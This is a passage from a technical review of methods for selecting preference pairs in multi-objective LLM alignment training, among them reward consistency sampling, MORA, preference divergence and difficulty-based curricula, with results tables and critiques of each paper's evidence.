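RCS is best on every measure in both experiments. With three objectives, the consistency rule again accounts for about a fifth of the gain in the average, 3.65 of 18.64 points. With four, the model's win rate is ten points lower than with three. Requiring agreement on conciseness limited the increase in length, but the model's answers are still slightly longer than the starting model's average of 1,200.

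In sequential training, the final model was more harmless when earlier rounds also used RCS. When all rounds after the first used it, the model had a harmless rate of 86.34%, a win rate of 75.52% and a TruthfulQA score of 67.04%. When only the last round, on truthfulness, used it, the harmless rate was 62.11%. The model had already lost most of its harmlessness in the helpfulness round, and consistent pairs in the last round restored little of it.

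Another experiment shows that requiring pairs to agree on an additional objective can lower the score on a different one. When Xu and colleagues dropped the helpfulness condition in the truthfulness round, keeping those for truthfulness and harmlessness, the harmless rate rose from 62.11% to 72.30% and the win rate fell from 76.14% to 72.90%. When they dropped the harmlessness condition instead, the harmless rate was 55.19% and the win rate 77.90%. The TruthfulQA score stayed near 68% throughout. A developer can thus shift the balance by choosing which objectives must agree, but requiring all three to agree doesn't give the best result on each.

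### Reward models, other language models and cost

RCS depends on the reward models used to decide which pairs are consistent. Xu and colleagues compared four sources of scores on HelpSteer2: log-probability ratios from DPO models trained on HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback, and explicit reward models trained on either dataset. Harmless rates ranged from 83.07% to 86.65% and win rates from 61.61% to 63.47%. All four sources gave a higher average than training on the unaltered pairs.

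This is good evidence that RCS doesn't need one particular reward model, but weaker evidence that it tolerates wrong scores, because the four sources may share biases, such as rating needless refusals or long answers too highly. A more direct test would be to reverse a known share of the scores and retrain.

The new pairs are also useful for other language models. Xu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on pairs generated by Llama 3 and reached a harmless rate of 95.76% and a win rate of 78.88% in simultaneous training, compared with 95.00% and 65.34% for RSDPO-W. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 80.76% and 61.98% when trained on pairs from its own responses, and 90.38% and 65.09% when trained on pairs from the larger model. The quality of the sampled responses evidently matters as well as consistency.

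Sampling responses for 10,000 prompts took 15 minutes on eight H800 GPUs, and training took 40 minutes. Together, they took 1.38 times as long as training alone. This total doesn't appear to include scoring time, but the dataset can be reused for several models.

### When ten responses contain no consistent pair

If two objectives rank a set of responses without ties, they agree on the order of at least one pair unless one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. For two unrelated rankings of ten responses, the probability of an exact reversal is one in 10!, or about one in 3.6 million.

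A consistent pair is less likely to exist when there are more objectives, because all of them must agree on it. The table gives the probability that no such pair exists when the rankings are unrelated.

| Responses, including the original two | Two objectives | Three objectives | Four objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 26% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00003% | 0.15% | – |

In their 2025 version, Xu and colleagues reported that with eight new responses per prompt, no prompts failed for two objectives and 30 failed for three. If the count covers their 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the failure rate for three objectives is 0.3%, about twice what unrelated rankings would give. In 2026 they plotted the failure rate for two to sixteen new responses, on a scale that runs to 60%. The rate fell as the number of responses grew. The calculated rate for four objectives and two new responses, 52%, would be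 near the top of that scale.

RCS can therefore find a consistent pair for almost every prompt, but such a pair is weak evidence that the objectives are compatible on that prompt. For example, if the more helpful of any two responses to a dangerous request is always the more harmful, the true rankings by helpfulness and harmlessness are exact opposites. A small scoring error that swaps two neighbouring responses in one ranking would still make that pair appear consistent. With ten responses and imperfect reward models, at least one such error is likely.

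Requiring a minimum score gap can remove some of these false pairs. Xu and colleagues tried a minimum gap of 0.2 with the 3-billion-parameter model. The harmless rate rose from 80.76% to 82.11% and the win rate from 61.98% to 62.36%, but both gains are within sampling error.

### What consistent pairs leave out

Two responses on the Pareto front cannot form a consistent pair, because one would then dominate the other. A dataset of consistent pairs can be used to teach the model that a response on the front is better than one below it, but it contains no direct comparisons between responses on the front.

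In the drain-cleaning example, responses D (full instructions that include a toxic mixture), E (a safe method) and F (a refusal) are all on the front, and only the vague and unsafe response G is below it. The consistent pairs are D–G and E–G. Simultaneous RCS with equal weights would choose E–G, which has the larger average gap. Sequential RCS for helpfulness would choose D–G, because D is more helpful than G and slightly less harmful, and training on that pair would make the toxic instructions more likely. The pair E–D would train the model to prefer the safe method, but the objectives conflict on it because D is rated as more helpful.

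In simultaneous training, a developer's weights still affect RCS, but only by influencing which consistent pairs are chosen. With 80% of the weight on harmlessness, Xu and colleagues measured a harmless rate of 97.50% and a win rate of 71.05%. With 80% on helpfulness, the rates were 93.84% and 78.75%. This range is fairly narrow for such different weights, much like the narrower fronts Li and colleagues found with few conflict pairs.

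Xu and colleagues also tested whether some conflict should stay in the data. They supplemented the RCS pairs with original UltraFeedback pairs that narrowly failed the consistency test (a gap between −1 and 0).

| Share of mildly inconsistent pairs | Harmless rate | Win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.42% | 71.13% | 77.78 |
| 5% | 83.07% | 71.67% | 77.37 |
| 10% | 82.11% | 73.04% | 77.58 |
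| 20% | 75.00% | 74.28% | 74.64 |

With up to 10% conflict, the average barely changes, and the differences on both measures are within sampling error. At 20%, the harmless rate is more than nine points lower than with pure RCS, while the win rate is three points higher. Strict consistency therefore isn't necessary for good results, but larger amounts of conflict clearly reduce harmlessness in this setting.

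The added pairs came from the original dataset, while RCS mostly uses the model's own responses, so the experiment changes both the source of the responses and their consistency. Adding the same number of consistent pairs from the original dataset would have separated the two effects. Xu and colleagues suggest keeping conflict pairs only for prompts where the objectives really conflict, but they didn't test this.

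The two main benchmarks, AdvBench and AlpacaEval, don't measure how well a model handles a request like the drain question, where it has to help and avoid harm in the same answer. A model could score perfectly on both by refusing every AdvBench request and answering every AlpacaEval instruction. AdvBench is also relatively easy. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, RCS had a harmless rate of 66.50%, compared with 53.50% for the resampling control.

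### MORA: rewriting the prompts

The prompts limit what new responses can achieve. When Xu and colleagues used only PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, RCS reached a harmless rate of 98.07% but a win rate of 62.36%, compared with a win rate of 77.01% when half the prompts came from UltraFeedback. They suggested that prompts written for safety training offer little opportunity to improve helpfulness.

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflict between objectives to prompts with a single intent, either harmless or harmful. They argue that sampling more responses to such prompts cannot raise the safety-helpfulness ceiling.

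Sampling 16, 32 or 64 responses per prompt hardly changed the distribution of helpfulness scores. On safety prompts, over 30% of responses received the lowest score. But the number of samples doesn't affect a fixed model's score distribution, only how precisely it is estimated. A larger sample should improve the best response found, which the distribution of all scores doesn't show.

For each prompt, the chosen response was the safe one with the highest reward score, and the rejected response was the unsafe one with the lowest. If no response was unsafe, the lowest-scoring safe response was rejected.

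| Responses per prompt | Sequential: harmless rate | Sequential: win rate | Simultaneous: harmless rate | Simultaneous: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.81% | 39.56% | 99.52% | 54.41% |
| 32 | 97.88% | 34.40% | 99.61% | 53.04% |
| 64 | 97.50% | 46.39% | 99.42% | 54.33% |

More sampling brought no steady improvement. The prompts may be the reason, but so may the selection rule, which also stayed the same and always required the chosen response to be safe. In sequential training with HelpSteer2, RCS sampled only eight responses per prompt and had a win rate of 62.85%, though with a lower harmless rate. A different way of choosing pairs can therefore change the balance without new prompts.

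Huang and colleagues' method, MORA, combines a harmful and a harmless request in one prompt:

1. Find safety prompts on which the model's responses have an average helpfulness below 3.5 out of 5.
2. Have a language model merge each of them with a random harmless request, in four different versions.
3. Sample eight responses to each version, label them as safe or unsafe, and score them with a reward model.
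4. Discard versions whose responses are all safe or all unsafe.
5. Keep the version with the largest difference between the best safe response and the worst unsafe one, and use these two as the preference pair.

In one example, the user asks how to have a neighbour's legally parked car towed and then asks about distorted thinking in cognitive behavioural therapy. The best answer refuses the first request and explains distorted thinking. It is better on both objectives than an answer that gives poor help with both requests, and more helpful than a complete refusal. The merged prompt therefore allows a dominating response, which the harmful request alone may not have allowed.

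Huang and colleagues replaced the safety pairs with 5,856 pairs of this kind. In sequential training on harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness with UltraFeedback, MORA scored 99.71%, 76.64% and 72.53% respectively. In Xu and colleagues' version of this experiment, RCS scored 86.34%, 75.52% and 67.04%, so MORA's advantage is large on harmlessness but negligible on helpfulness.

MORA's simultaneous result is less impressive than Huang and colleagues claim. They report a harmless rate of 96.54%, a win rate of 79.13% and an average of 86.67, but the mean of the first two figures is 87.84. The printed average is the same as RCS's, and RCS is missing from their list of baselines even though they used Xu and colleagues' published responses. Compared with RCS, MORA's harmless rate is higher by one answer in 520 and its win rate by 2.1 points, which is within sampling error.

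Their comparison with MODPO in sequential training is also unreliable, because the figures in the MODPO row match results that Xu and colleagues reported for other methods. The UltraFeedback figures match those for RSDPO-W, and the HelpSteer2 figures match those for DPO on mixed data.

MORA uses Llama Guard 3 both to label the responses from which it builds pairs and to measure the harmless rate on AdvBench. Training can therefore teach the model to match Llama Guard 3's judgements, including its mistakes. RCS used different scorers for its pairs, so the comparison on harmlessness may favour MORA.

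Huang and colleagues added up to 5,000 of the merged prompts to 10,000 ordinary safety pairs. The harmless rate quickly rose above 97%, and the win rate rose steadily to as much as 73%. But each merged prompt also contains a harmless request for help, so adding them gave the model more practice at being helpful during safety training. Adding the same harmless requests as separate prompts would show whether merging matters. Even if it does, a prompt that combines two separable requests is easier to resolve than one where the useful information is itself dangerous.

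## Selecting pairs by how strongly the objectives agree (2025 to 2026)

Adding new responses and prompts requires extra sampling and scoring. Developers can instead keep the existing dataset, rank its pairs by how strongly the objectives agree on each, and train on the top-ranked pairs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues proposed such a ranking in *Beyond Single* (2025), based on a quantity they call preference divergence, and published a revised version at ICLR in 2026. Their rule accepts a pair whose chosen response is worse on one objective if that response is sufficiently better on the others.

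The method is meant for datasets in which an annotator judges each pair on only one aspect, such as truthfulness or helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues argue that people judge a single aspect more reliably than they judge which response is better overall. Each pair still needs only one label, so annotation costs no more than usual. But the aspect varies from pair to pair, and the dataset doesn't record which response annotators would have preferred on the other aspects.

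### The loss behind preference divergence

Suppose there are κ aspects and the developer wants a high average reward across them. For a pair labelled on aspect $k$, the derivation that led to MODPO gives the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\kappa\beta m + \text{PD}\big), \qquad \text{PD} = -\sum_{j \neq k} \Delta_j,$$

where $m$ is the implicit reward margin and $\Delta_j$ the score gap on aspect $j$. This is MODPO's loss with equal weights, extended to κ objectives. PD, the preference divergence, is its offset inside the sigmoid. A negative value means that the other aspects, taken together, also favour the chosen response. A positive value means that they favour the rejected one.

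Zhang and colleagues called this loss DMPO in 2025 and DFPO, for direct fine-grained preference optimisation, in 2026. They tested it but don't recommend it, because errors in the estimated gaps directly affect the model's updates and pairs with a small weight still take up computing time. They prefer to calculate PD once, keep the pairs with the most negative values, and train on those with ordinary DPO. The developer chooses what share of pairs to keep, called the budget.

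### Estimating the missing gaps

Since each pair has only one label, the gaps on the other aspects have to come from reward models:

1. Train a reward model for each aspect on 30% of the preference data. In practice, Zhang and colleagues trained one model with 3 billion parameters and gave it a different system prompt for each aspect.
2. Use the model for each aspect to estimate the gap on pairs that annotators labelled on a different aspect.
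3. Divide each gap by a high quantile of the absolute gaps on the same aspect, such as the 98th percentile, and clip the result to between −1 and 1.
4. Add up the scaled gaps and reverse the sign. With four aspects, PD lies between −3 and 3.

The third step puts the aspects on a common scale and stops a few extreme scores from dominating the sum. It also gives the aspects equal weight, so if responses hardly differ on one aspect, the scaling makes those small gaps count as much as large gaps on the others.

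Reward models tend to score long responses higher, and summing three gaps makes this worse because the shared length bias is added three times, while independent errors partly cancel. Zhang and colleagues balance the training data between pairs with a longer chosen response and pairs with a shorter one. They also subtract a penalty ρ per unit of length, both in the reward model's loss and in the estimated gap. A reward model that can represent length perfectly could cancel this penalty by adding the same amount back, so the correction presumably works because training is brief and starts with a bias towards short responses. With a Qwen2.5 model on UltraFeedback, the win rate was 11.70% without the penalty, 13.81% at ρ = 0.001 and 11.85% at ρ = 0.1.

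The shared reward model may introduce another bias, because it is trained on the labels of some pairs under one system prompt and later scores the same pairs under the other prompts. If it has memorized which response was chosen, it will overstate the agreement on those pairs. Using a separate model for each aspect would avoid this.

### Summed agreement and unanimity

Reward consistency requires all objectives to agree on a pair, while preference divergence adds up the gaps. Four invented pairs illustrate the difference, each with a label on one aspect and estimated gaps on three others. The last column gives the weight factor each pair would have at the start of training under the DFPO loss.

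| Pair | Gaps on the other three aspects | Unanimous | PD | Weight factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.7, +0.7, +0.7 | Yes | −2.10 | 0.89 |
| 2 | +1.0, +0.9, −0.1 | No | −1.80 | 0.86 |
| 3 | +0.9, +0.9, −1.0 | No | −0.80 | 0.69 |
| 4 | +0.05, +0.05, +0.05 | Yes | −0.15 | 0.54 |

Pair 2 fails the unanimity test because of a small loss on one aspect, but it ranks second by the sum. Pair 4 passes the test even though its two responses are practically equal, and it ranks last by the sum. The sum seems the more sensible rule for these two pairs. The problem is that it also places pair 3 above pair 4, even though pair 3's chosen response is about as bad as the scale allows on one aspect.

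The sum is also less sensitive to noise in the scores than a unanimity test. Suppose the true gaps on three aspects are all +0.3 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. A unanimity test would wrongly discard 40% of these pairs, because at least one estimate would be negative. The sum would be positive for 96% of them.

The two rules are linked because clipping limits each gap to at most 1, so three gaps can add up to more than 2 only if all of them are positive. A pair with a PD below −2 is always consistent, provided the estimates are right. But a budget of 30% probably also includes many pairs with a PD well above −2, since Zhang and colleagues found that most PD values lie near zero. Selecting by rank also fills the budget however much the aspects disagree. If the three gaps were unrelated to each other and to the label, only one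 pair in eight would be consistent, and at least 58% of the pairs in a 30% selection would be conflict pairs.

With only two objectives, PD is the negated gap on the second objective, so every consistent pair ranks above every conflict pair. Selecting by PD therefore amounts to reward consistency with a preference for large gaps, as long as the budget does not exceed the share of consistent pairs.

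### What the selection theorem establishes

Zhang and colleagues justify the ranking with a theorem. They look for the subset of a given size for which ordinary DPO on that subset alone gives the lowest DFPO loss on the whole dataset. Finding it directly would mean training a model on every possible subset, so they derive lower and upper bounds on the loss and prove that choosing the pairs with the most negative PD values minimises both bounds.

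For example, with a margin of zero, a pair with a PD of −1.8, where the aspects agree, has a DFPO loss of 1.95, and a pair with a PD of +1.8 has a loss of 0.15. If training raises $\kappa\beta m$ to 2 on either pair, the loss falls by 1.35 on the first pair and by only 0.13 on the second. Training on the first pair therefore reduces the total loss about ten times as much.

The theorem depends on conditions on the trained model's margins. With rewards between 0 and 1 and four aspects, the upper limit for $\beta m$ on the selected pairs must exceed the limit for its average on the discarded pairs by at least 1.5. That is plausible, given the value of 2.86 from Liu and Yan's DPO run. The proof for the upper bound also needs a positive margin on every selected pair, which is a much stricter condition. If the model still favours the rejected response in even one selected pair, the guaranteed minimum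 is negative and the same argument leads to the opposite selection.

Minimising both bounds doesn't necessarily minimise the loss between them. Under the theorem, a subset with bounds of 0.3 and 0.9 ranks ahead of one with bounds of 0.4 and 1.0, but its loss could be 0.8 while the other's is 0.5. The proof also keeps the limits on the margins fixed across subsets, although the margins depend on which pairs the model trains on.

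The theorem assumes the true gaps are known, whereas the method estimates them. It also gives every aspect the same weight and doesn't determine how many pairs to keep. Even if the theorem were about the loss itself, a low loss on the training pairs wouldn't guarantee that the model will write better answers to new prompts or improve on each aspect separately.

### Results on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer

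Zhang and colleagues built 63,452 pairs from UltraFeedback, which rates responses on four aspects, and 18,010 from HelpSteer, which uses five. For each prompt, they paired the response that had the highest average rating with another picked at random. They then labelled one response as preferred using the ratings on a randomly chosen aspect. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B models and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

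The table shows the results for Llama. The selection methods kept 30% of UltraFeedback and 50% of HelpSteer.

| Training | UltraFeedback: win rate | Length-controlled | GPU hours | HelpSteer: win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.08% | 14.00% | – | 4.52% | 8.25% |
| All pairs, single-aspect labels | 15.18% | 21.14% | 33.6 | 5.55% | 9.97% |
| All pairs, overall label | 14.35% | 19.96% | 33.6 | 5.75% | 9.95% |
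| All pairs, label from average rating | 16.63% | 22.21% | 33.6 | 6.18% | 9.55% |
| All pairs, DFPO loss | 19.42% | 24.73% | 42.1 | 6.01% | 10.35% |
| Random selection | 14.72% | 19.56% | 10.1 | 5.53% | 8.50% |
| Selection with one reward model | 19.64% | 23.34% | 16.2 | 6.58% | 10.46% |
| Selection by preference divergence | 21.00% | 26.11% | 18.6 | 7.55% | 12.13% |

Preference divergence has the highest win rate in every column. Its total GPU time (including the time for the reward model) was little more than half that of training on all of UltraFeedback.

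It even beat training on all pairs with labels from the average rating. Those labels already follow the average the method aims for, so the gain can't come only from removing labels that contradict that average. Pairs on which the objectives agree only weakly seem to be poor training data even with the right label.

Most of the improvement doesn't depend on separate aspects, however. Preference divergence beat random selection by 6.28 points in the UltraFeedback win rate, and selection with a single reward model trained on all the labels together achieved 4.92 of those points. The remaining 1.36 points are about the size of the sampling error on AlpacaEval's 805 questions. Stronger evidence for separate aspects comes from the length-controlled figures, where they account for 2.77 of 6.55 points, and from the consistency of the results. With Qwen, preference divergence beat the single reward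 model by 4.1 points on UltraFeedback and 2.0 on HelpSteer, again with length control.

The advantage also depends on the budget. In a second evaluation, on 1,030 instructions from five test sets, a Qwen model compared each trained model's answers with those of the Llama model trained on overall labels. The win score is 1 when wins and losses balance and 2 when the trained model wins every comparison. At a budget of 30%, preference divergence scored 1.24 and the single reward model 1.18. At 50%, preference divergence scored 1.22 and the single reward model 1.24. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to the judge's bias toward long answers and report that their method keeps its lead when answer length is controlled for.

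They also tried a dataset of 30,000 pairs from Taobao Live, a live-shopping service for which a language model writes sales scripts. The dataset covers four aspects that they describe as compatible: truthfulness, relevance, expressiveness and style. Training on the half of the pairs chosen by preference divergence gave a win score of 1.53 against the model before preference training, compared with 1.33 for all pairs and 1.32 for a random half.

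### Rising levels of conflict

To test the effect of conflict, Zhang and colleagues made three versions of the UltraFeedback dataset by changing how often each aspect decided the label. In these versions, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels contradicted the overall preference. The table above uses the 10% version.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate, 10% conflict | 30% conflict | Win score, 10% conflict | 20% conflict | 30% conflict |
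|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, DPO | 21.14% | 16.44% | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| All pairs, DFPO loss | 24.73% | 20.99% | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Random 30% | 19.56% | 18.82% | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| One reward model, 30% | 23.34% | 21.76% | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| Preference divergence, 30% | 26.11% | 24.71% | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.21 |

As conflict rose, length-controlled win rate fell by 4.7 points with training on all pairs, 1.4 with selection by preference divergence, and 3.7 with the DFPO loss, which uses the same estimated gaps but keeps every pair. The DFPO result would be expected because its offset can shrink an update but can't reverse it, so the damage still grows with the number of conflict pairs.

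At 30% conflict, training on a random subset worked better than training on the whole dataset, even though both should contain about the same share of conflict pairs. Part of the benefit of selection at this level therefore comes from training less on bad labels.

Reversing the rule, by training on the 30% of pairs with the highest PD values, gave a win score of 0.63 at 10% conflict, almost the same as the starting model's 0.64. At most a third of those pairs can have contradicted the overall preference, because only 10% of pairs in the whole dataset did. At 30% conflict, the score fell to 0.47, so training made the model clearly worse.

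### Poor data or real trade-offs

Discarding pairs with a high PD is harmless if their labels are mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues largely assume. The assumption is reasonable for UltraFeedback, because a false answer is rarely the more helpful one and an answer that ignores the instructions is rarely of much use. One response in every pair also has the highest average rating, so a label that favors the other response often rests on a small difference in a single GPT-4 rating, and that difference may well be noise.

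The experiments don't confirm the assumption, though. The judges assess overall quality, so a correct label that favours the less helpful but more honest response would lower the score just as a wrong label would. Some trade-offs between aspects of quality are also real, since admitting that one doesn't know the answer can be more honest but less helpful than a good guess. HelpSteer's verbosity and complexity ratings describe a response's style as much as its quality, and a short, simple answer may be the best one.

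For helpfulness and harmlessness the assumption is doubtful, and no published test of preference divergence includes harmlessness. Summing the gaps could be dangerous, because several aspects of quality can outweigh a single aspect of safety. In the drain-cleaning example, a helpfulness label favours response D, which includes the toxic mixture, over the refusal F. Suppose the other aspects are relevance, detail and harmlessness, with scaled gaps of +1, +1 and −1. The pair has a PD of −1 and ranks well above a pair with three small positive gaps. Ordinary DPO would make the dangerous instructions more likely, without weakening the update to account for the harm. Because the gaps are clipped, harmlessness can also never count for more than 1, however serious the danger.

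When helpfulness and harmlessness are the only objectives, harmlessness cannot be outvoted, but the selection budget can exceed the number of consistent pairs. Lee and colleagues measured 26% agreement on HH-RLHF prompts. At that rate, a budget of 30% would include all the consistent pairs, and the rest would be conflict pairs.

Zhang and colleagues mention that future work could weight the aspects differently or use an objective based on the worst aspect instead of the average. Ranking pairs by their smallest gap would follow the second idea. In the earlier table, it would put pair 4 ahead of pair 2, as unanimity does, but would still put pair 1 first because all its gaps are large. This would prevent the other aspects from outweighing a safety aspect, but it would make the ranking more sensitive to errors in a single score.

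### Selection by a single score gap

Several methods rank pairs by a single score gap, regardless of which objective it measures. The single reward model in the experiments above was used this way. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) examined this approach in detail in *Less is More*. They argue that wrong labels cancel part of what a model learns from correct ones, and that choosing pairs with large gaps counteracts this because their labels are less likely to be wrong.

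They compared two gaps. The external gap comes from a separate reward model. The implicit gap is the implicit reward margin of a small model that they had first trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. The two are only weakly correlated on UltraFeedback, and many pairs with a large positive gap on one have a strongly negative gap on the other. Their method, BeeS, combines both. It converts each gap into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right and, assuming independent errors, calculates

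$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}.$$

Two probabilities of 0.7 combine to give 0.84, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.69. This combination also amounts to a sum, in this case of log-odds, but a probability near zero adds a very large negative number. A gap of −2 or less sets the probability to zero and normally excludes the pair regardless of the other score. BeeS therefore behaves like preference divergence for moderate gaps and like a unanimity rule for extreme ones.

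Deng and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways. GPT-4 judged the win rates.

| Pairs | Reddit TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| Largest external gap | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| Largest implicit gap | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| BeeS | 83.25% | 90.25% | 91.68% |
| Full dataset | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

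Used alone, the implicit gap did much worse than random selection on the summaries, and the external gap did no better than random on HH-RLHF. Deng and colleagues attribute the external gap's result to the reward model's unfamiliarity with this kind of data. Conflicting objectives may also contribute, because a single scorer cannot match both the helpfulness and the harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF where the two objectives disagree. The test wouldn't reveal such a conflict, because GPT-4 judged which response was "more helpful or harmless".

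BeeS combines two estimates of the same preference, so it makes sense to treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. Doing the same with two different objectives would require assuming that disagreement indicates poor data, which is doubtful for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Researchers also disagree about whether to keep the pairs with large gaps. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends the pairs with the smallest implicit gaps, because they produce larger gradients, and reports that training on 10% of the data, chosen this way, matched training on the full dataset. In Deng and colleagues' UltraFeedback test, training on pairs with an implicit gap near zero gave a win rate of 77.14%, below the 82.86% for random pairs.

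## What makes a preference pair difficult (2025 to 2026)

Whether pairs with large or small score gaps make better training data depends on what makes a pair difficult. Researchers also have to define difficulty before they can order pairs in a curriculum. Curry-DPO measured it by the score gap alone. Later researchers measured it by a model's errors, took the prompt into account, or kept the score gap but trained pairs with small gaps using a different loss.

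### Difficulty as the loss on unseen pairs

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) rate a pair by how late in training a model learns to tell its two responses apart. A pair's learned step is the training step after which $\beta m$ stays above 0.4, where $m$ is the implicit reward margin. Their main experiments use $\beta = 0.01$, so the margin must stay above 40. They tracked 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback over 40 training runs, training each of four models on ten subsets of the training data. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time, so difficulty seems to be a fairly stable property of a pair, at least for models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

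Finding the learned step requires testing every pair after every update. Gao and colleagues therefore use a cheaper substitute, the validation loss:

1. Split the dataset into random halves and train one model with DPO on each half.
2. Use each model to compute the DPO loss on the half it has not seen.
3. Repeat with two more random splits and average the three losses for each pair.

For each of the four models, this loss had a correlation of 0.92 or 0.93 with the average learned step.

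The validation loss equals 0.69 when the model has no preference and is higher when it favours the rejected response. A loss above 0.69 therefore means the label contradicts what the model learned from other pairs. The label may be wrong, the pair may require a skill the model lacks, or the label may follow a different objective from most of the dataset.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* argues for choosing pairs with small implicit reward gaps because they produce larger gradients, but this argument covers only gaps of zero or more. A negative gap gives a pair even more weight in the gradient, whether or not its label is right, so the size of the gradient doesn't show whether a difficult pair is useful.

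### Limited capacity or wrong labels

Gao and colleagues argue that the most difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained three Qwen 2.5 models on the 7,000 pairs in Argilla-7k, ordered from easy to difficult. Performance peaked after about 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one, so larger models could evidently use more of the difficult pairs. These percentages are rough because they come from parabolas fitted to ten runs per model.

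To test whether wrong labels caused the drop in performance, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of the pairs. Performance still dropped, so they concluded that label errors are not the main cause. But reversing every label helps only if most are wrong. If 30% were wrong, the reversal would leave 70% wrong. They also print the three pairs with the highest loss and describe two as mislabelled. In one, the user asks for punctuation in a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response adds it, while the chosen response goes on to describe the coastline at length.

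In another of their comparisons, which is better evidence, reversing only the labels that a reward model classified as wrong raised the length-controlled win rate by less than one percentage point over ordinary DPO. Errors that this reward model can detect therefore explain little of the problem.

### Dropping the difficult half

Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO keeps the half of the UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest validation loss and trains on them from easy to difficult. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

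| Training | Mistral 7B: win rate | Length-controlled | Llama 3 8B: win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 12.5% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% |

The gains are large, but Gao and colleagues took most of the baseline figures from an earlier paper, so the two rows may differ in more than the choice of pairs. They also acknowledge that Selective DPO favours longer answers. Pang and colleagues later evaluated it with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On Llama 3, it had a higher raw win rate than DPO (30.43% compared with 16.77%) but a slightly lower length-controlled win rate (8.85% compared with 9.37%). On a version of Llama 3 already tuned to follow instructions, its length-controlled win rate was only 3.25%, compared with 19.53% for DPO. Part of the original gain may therefore reflect longer answers, and the method may need retuning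 for other models.

Dropping difficult pairs can also remove examples of a skill from the training data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral scored 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the loss of mathematical pairs, which are often difficult.

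### Prompt complexity and distinguishability

A score gap measures how clearly two responses differ, but not how hard the prompt is. *2D-Curri-DPO* (Li and Zhang, 2025) compares a request to solve $2x+5=15$ with one to prove Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem. The response pairs for these two prompts could have the same score gap, and a curriculum based on the gap would treat them alike.

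They therefore use two measures. For prompt complexity (PC), the model writes ten responses before preference training begins. A second, fixed language model computes the perplexity of each, which is high when the text is hard to predict:

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big), \qquad \text{PC}(x) = \underset{i=1,\dots,10}{\text{StdDev}}\; \text{PPL}(y_i\mid x).$$

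Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the response. Pairwise distinguishability (PD) is the absolute score gap under an external judge:

$$\text{PD} = |S(y_w\mid x) - S(y_l\mid x)|.$$

On 1,000 UltraFeedback prompts, complexity correlated with human ratings of difficulty (0.68) and with the number of reasoning steps needed (0.71). But responses can also vary for reasons other than difficulty. For example, a simple prompt could get a high complexity value if the model sometimes refuses it as a borderline request with a stock phrase and sometimes answers it at length.

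Li and Zhang divide complexity and distinguishability into thirds, giving nine cells. Rank 1 is the easiest third, which means low complexity or a large gap between the responses. In the next table, the first digit of each cell is its complexity rank and the second is its distinguishability rank, so 13 means simple prompts with close responses.

| Path | Order of the cells |
|---|---|
| Complexity first | 11, 12, 13, 21, 22, 23, 31, 32, 33 |
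| Distinguishability first | 11, 21, 31, 12, 22, 32, 13, 23, 33 |
| Sum of ranks, ties by complexity | 11, 12, 21, 13, 22, 31, 23, 32, 33 |
| Sum of ranks, ties by distinguishability | 11, 21, 12, 31, 22, 13, 32, 23, 33 |

Each stage also reuses some pairs from the previous cell, to soften the transition.

The 2026 version of the method, published at KDD, adds a self-paced curriculum. After each stage, it measures how much the DPO loss has fallen on held-out pairs from each unvisited cell, then trains on the cell with the largest drop. On UltraFeedback, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the last path in the table, so only about three of the 36 pairs of cells were in a different order. Li and Zhang also say that the curriculum occasionally returns to earlier cells, although their rule allows only unvisited ones.

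### When to replace the reference model

Curry-DPO replaced the reference model after every round. Li and Zhang replace it only when the current model has moved far enough away, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\hat D = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] > 0.05.$$

They check this every 100 steps. Thresholds of 0.03 and 0.10 both gave worse results.

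The formula requires responses sampled from the current model, but Li and Zhang report reusing the log-probabilities already computed for the DPO loss, which are for the responses in the dataset. DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair. The estimate would then be negative and never trigger an update, however far the model had moved. Replacing the reference model also complicates the self-paced rule, because it changes the DPO loss on every cell even if the trained model stays the same.

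### Results and the random-order control

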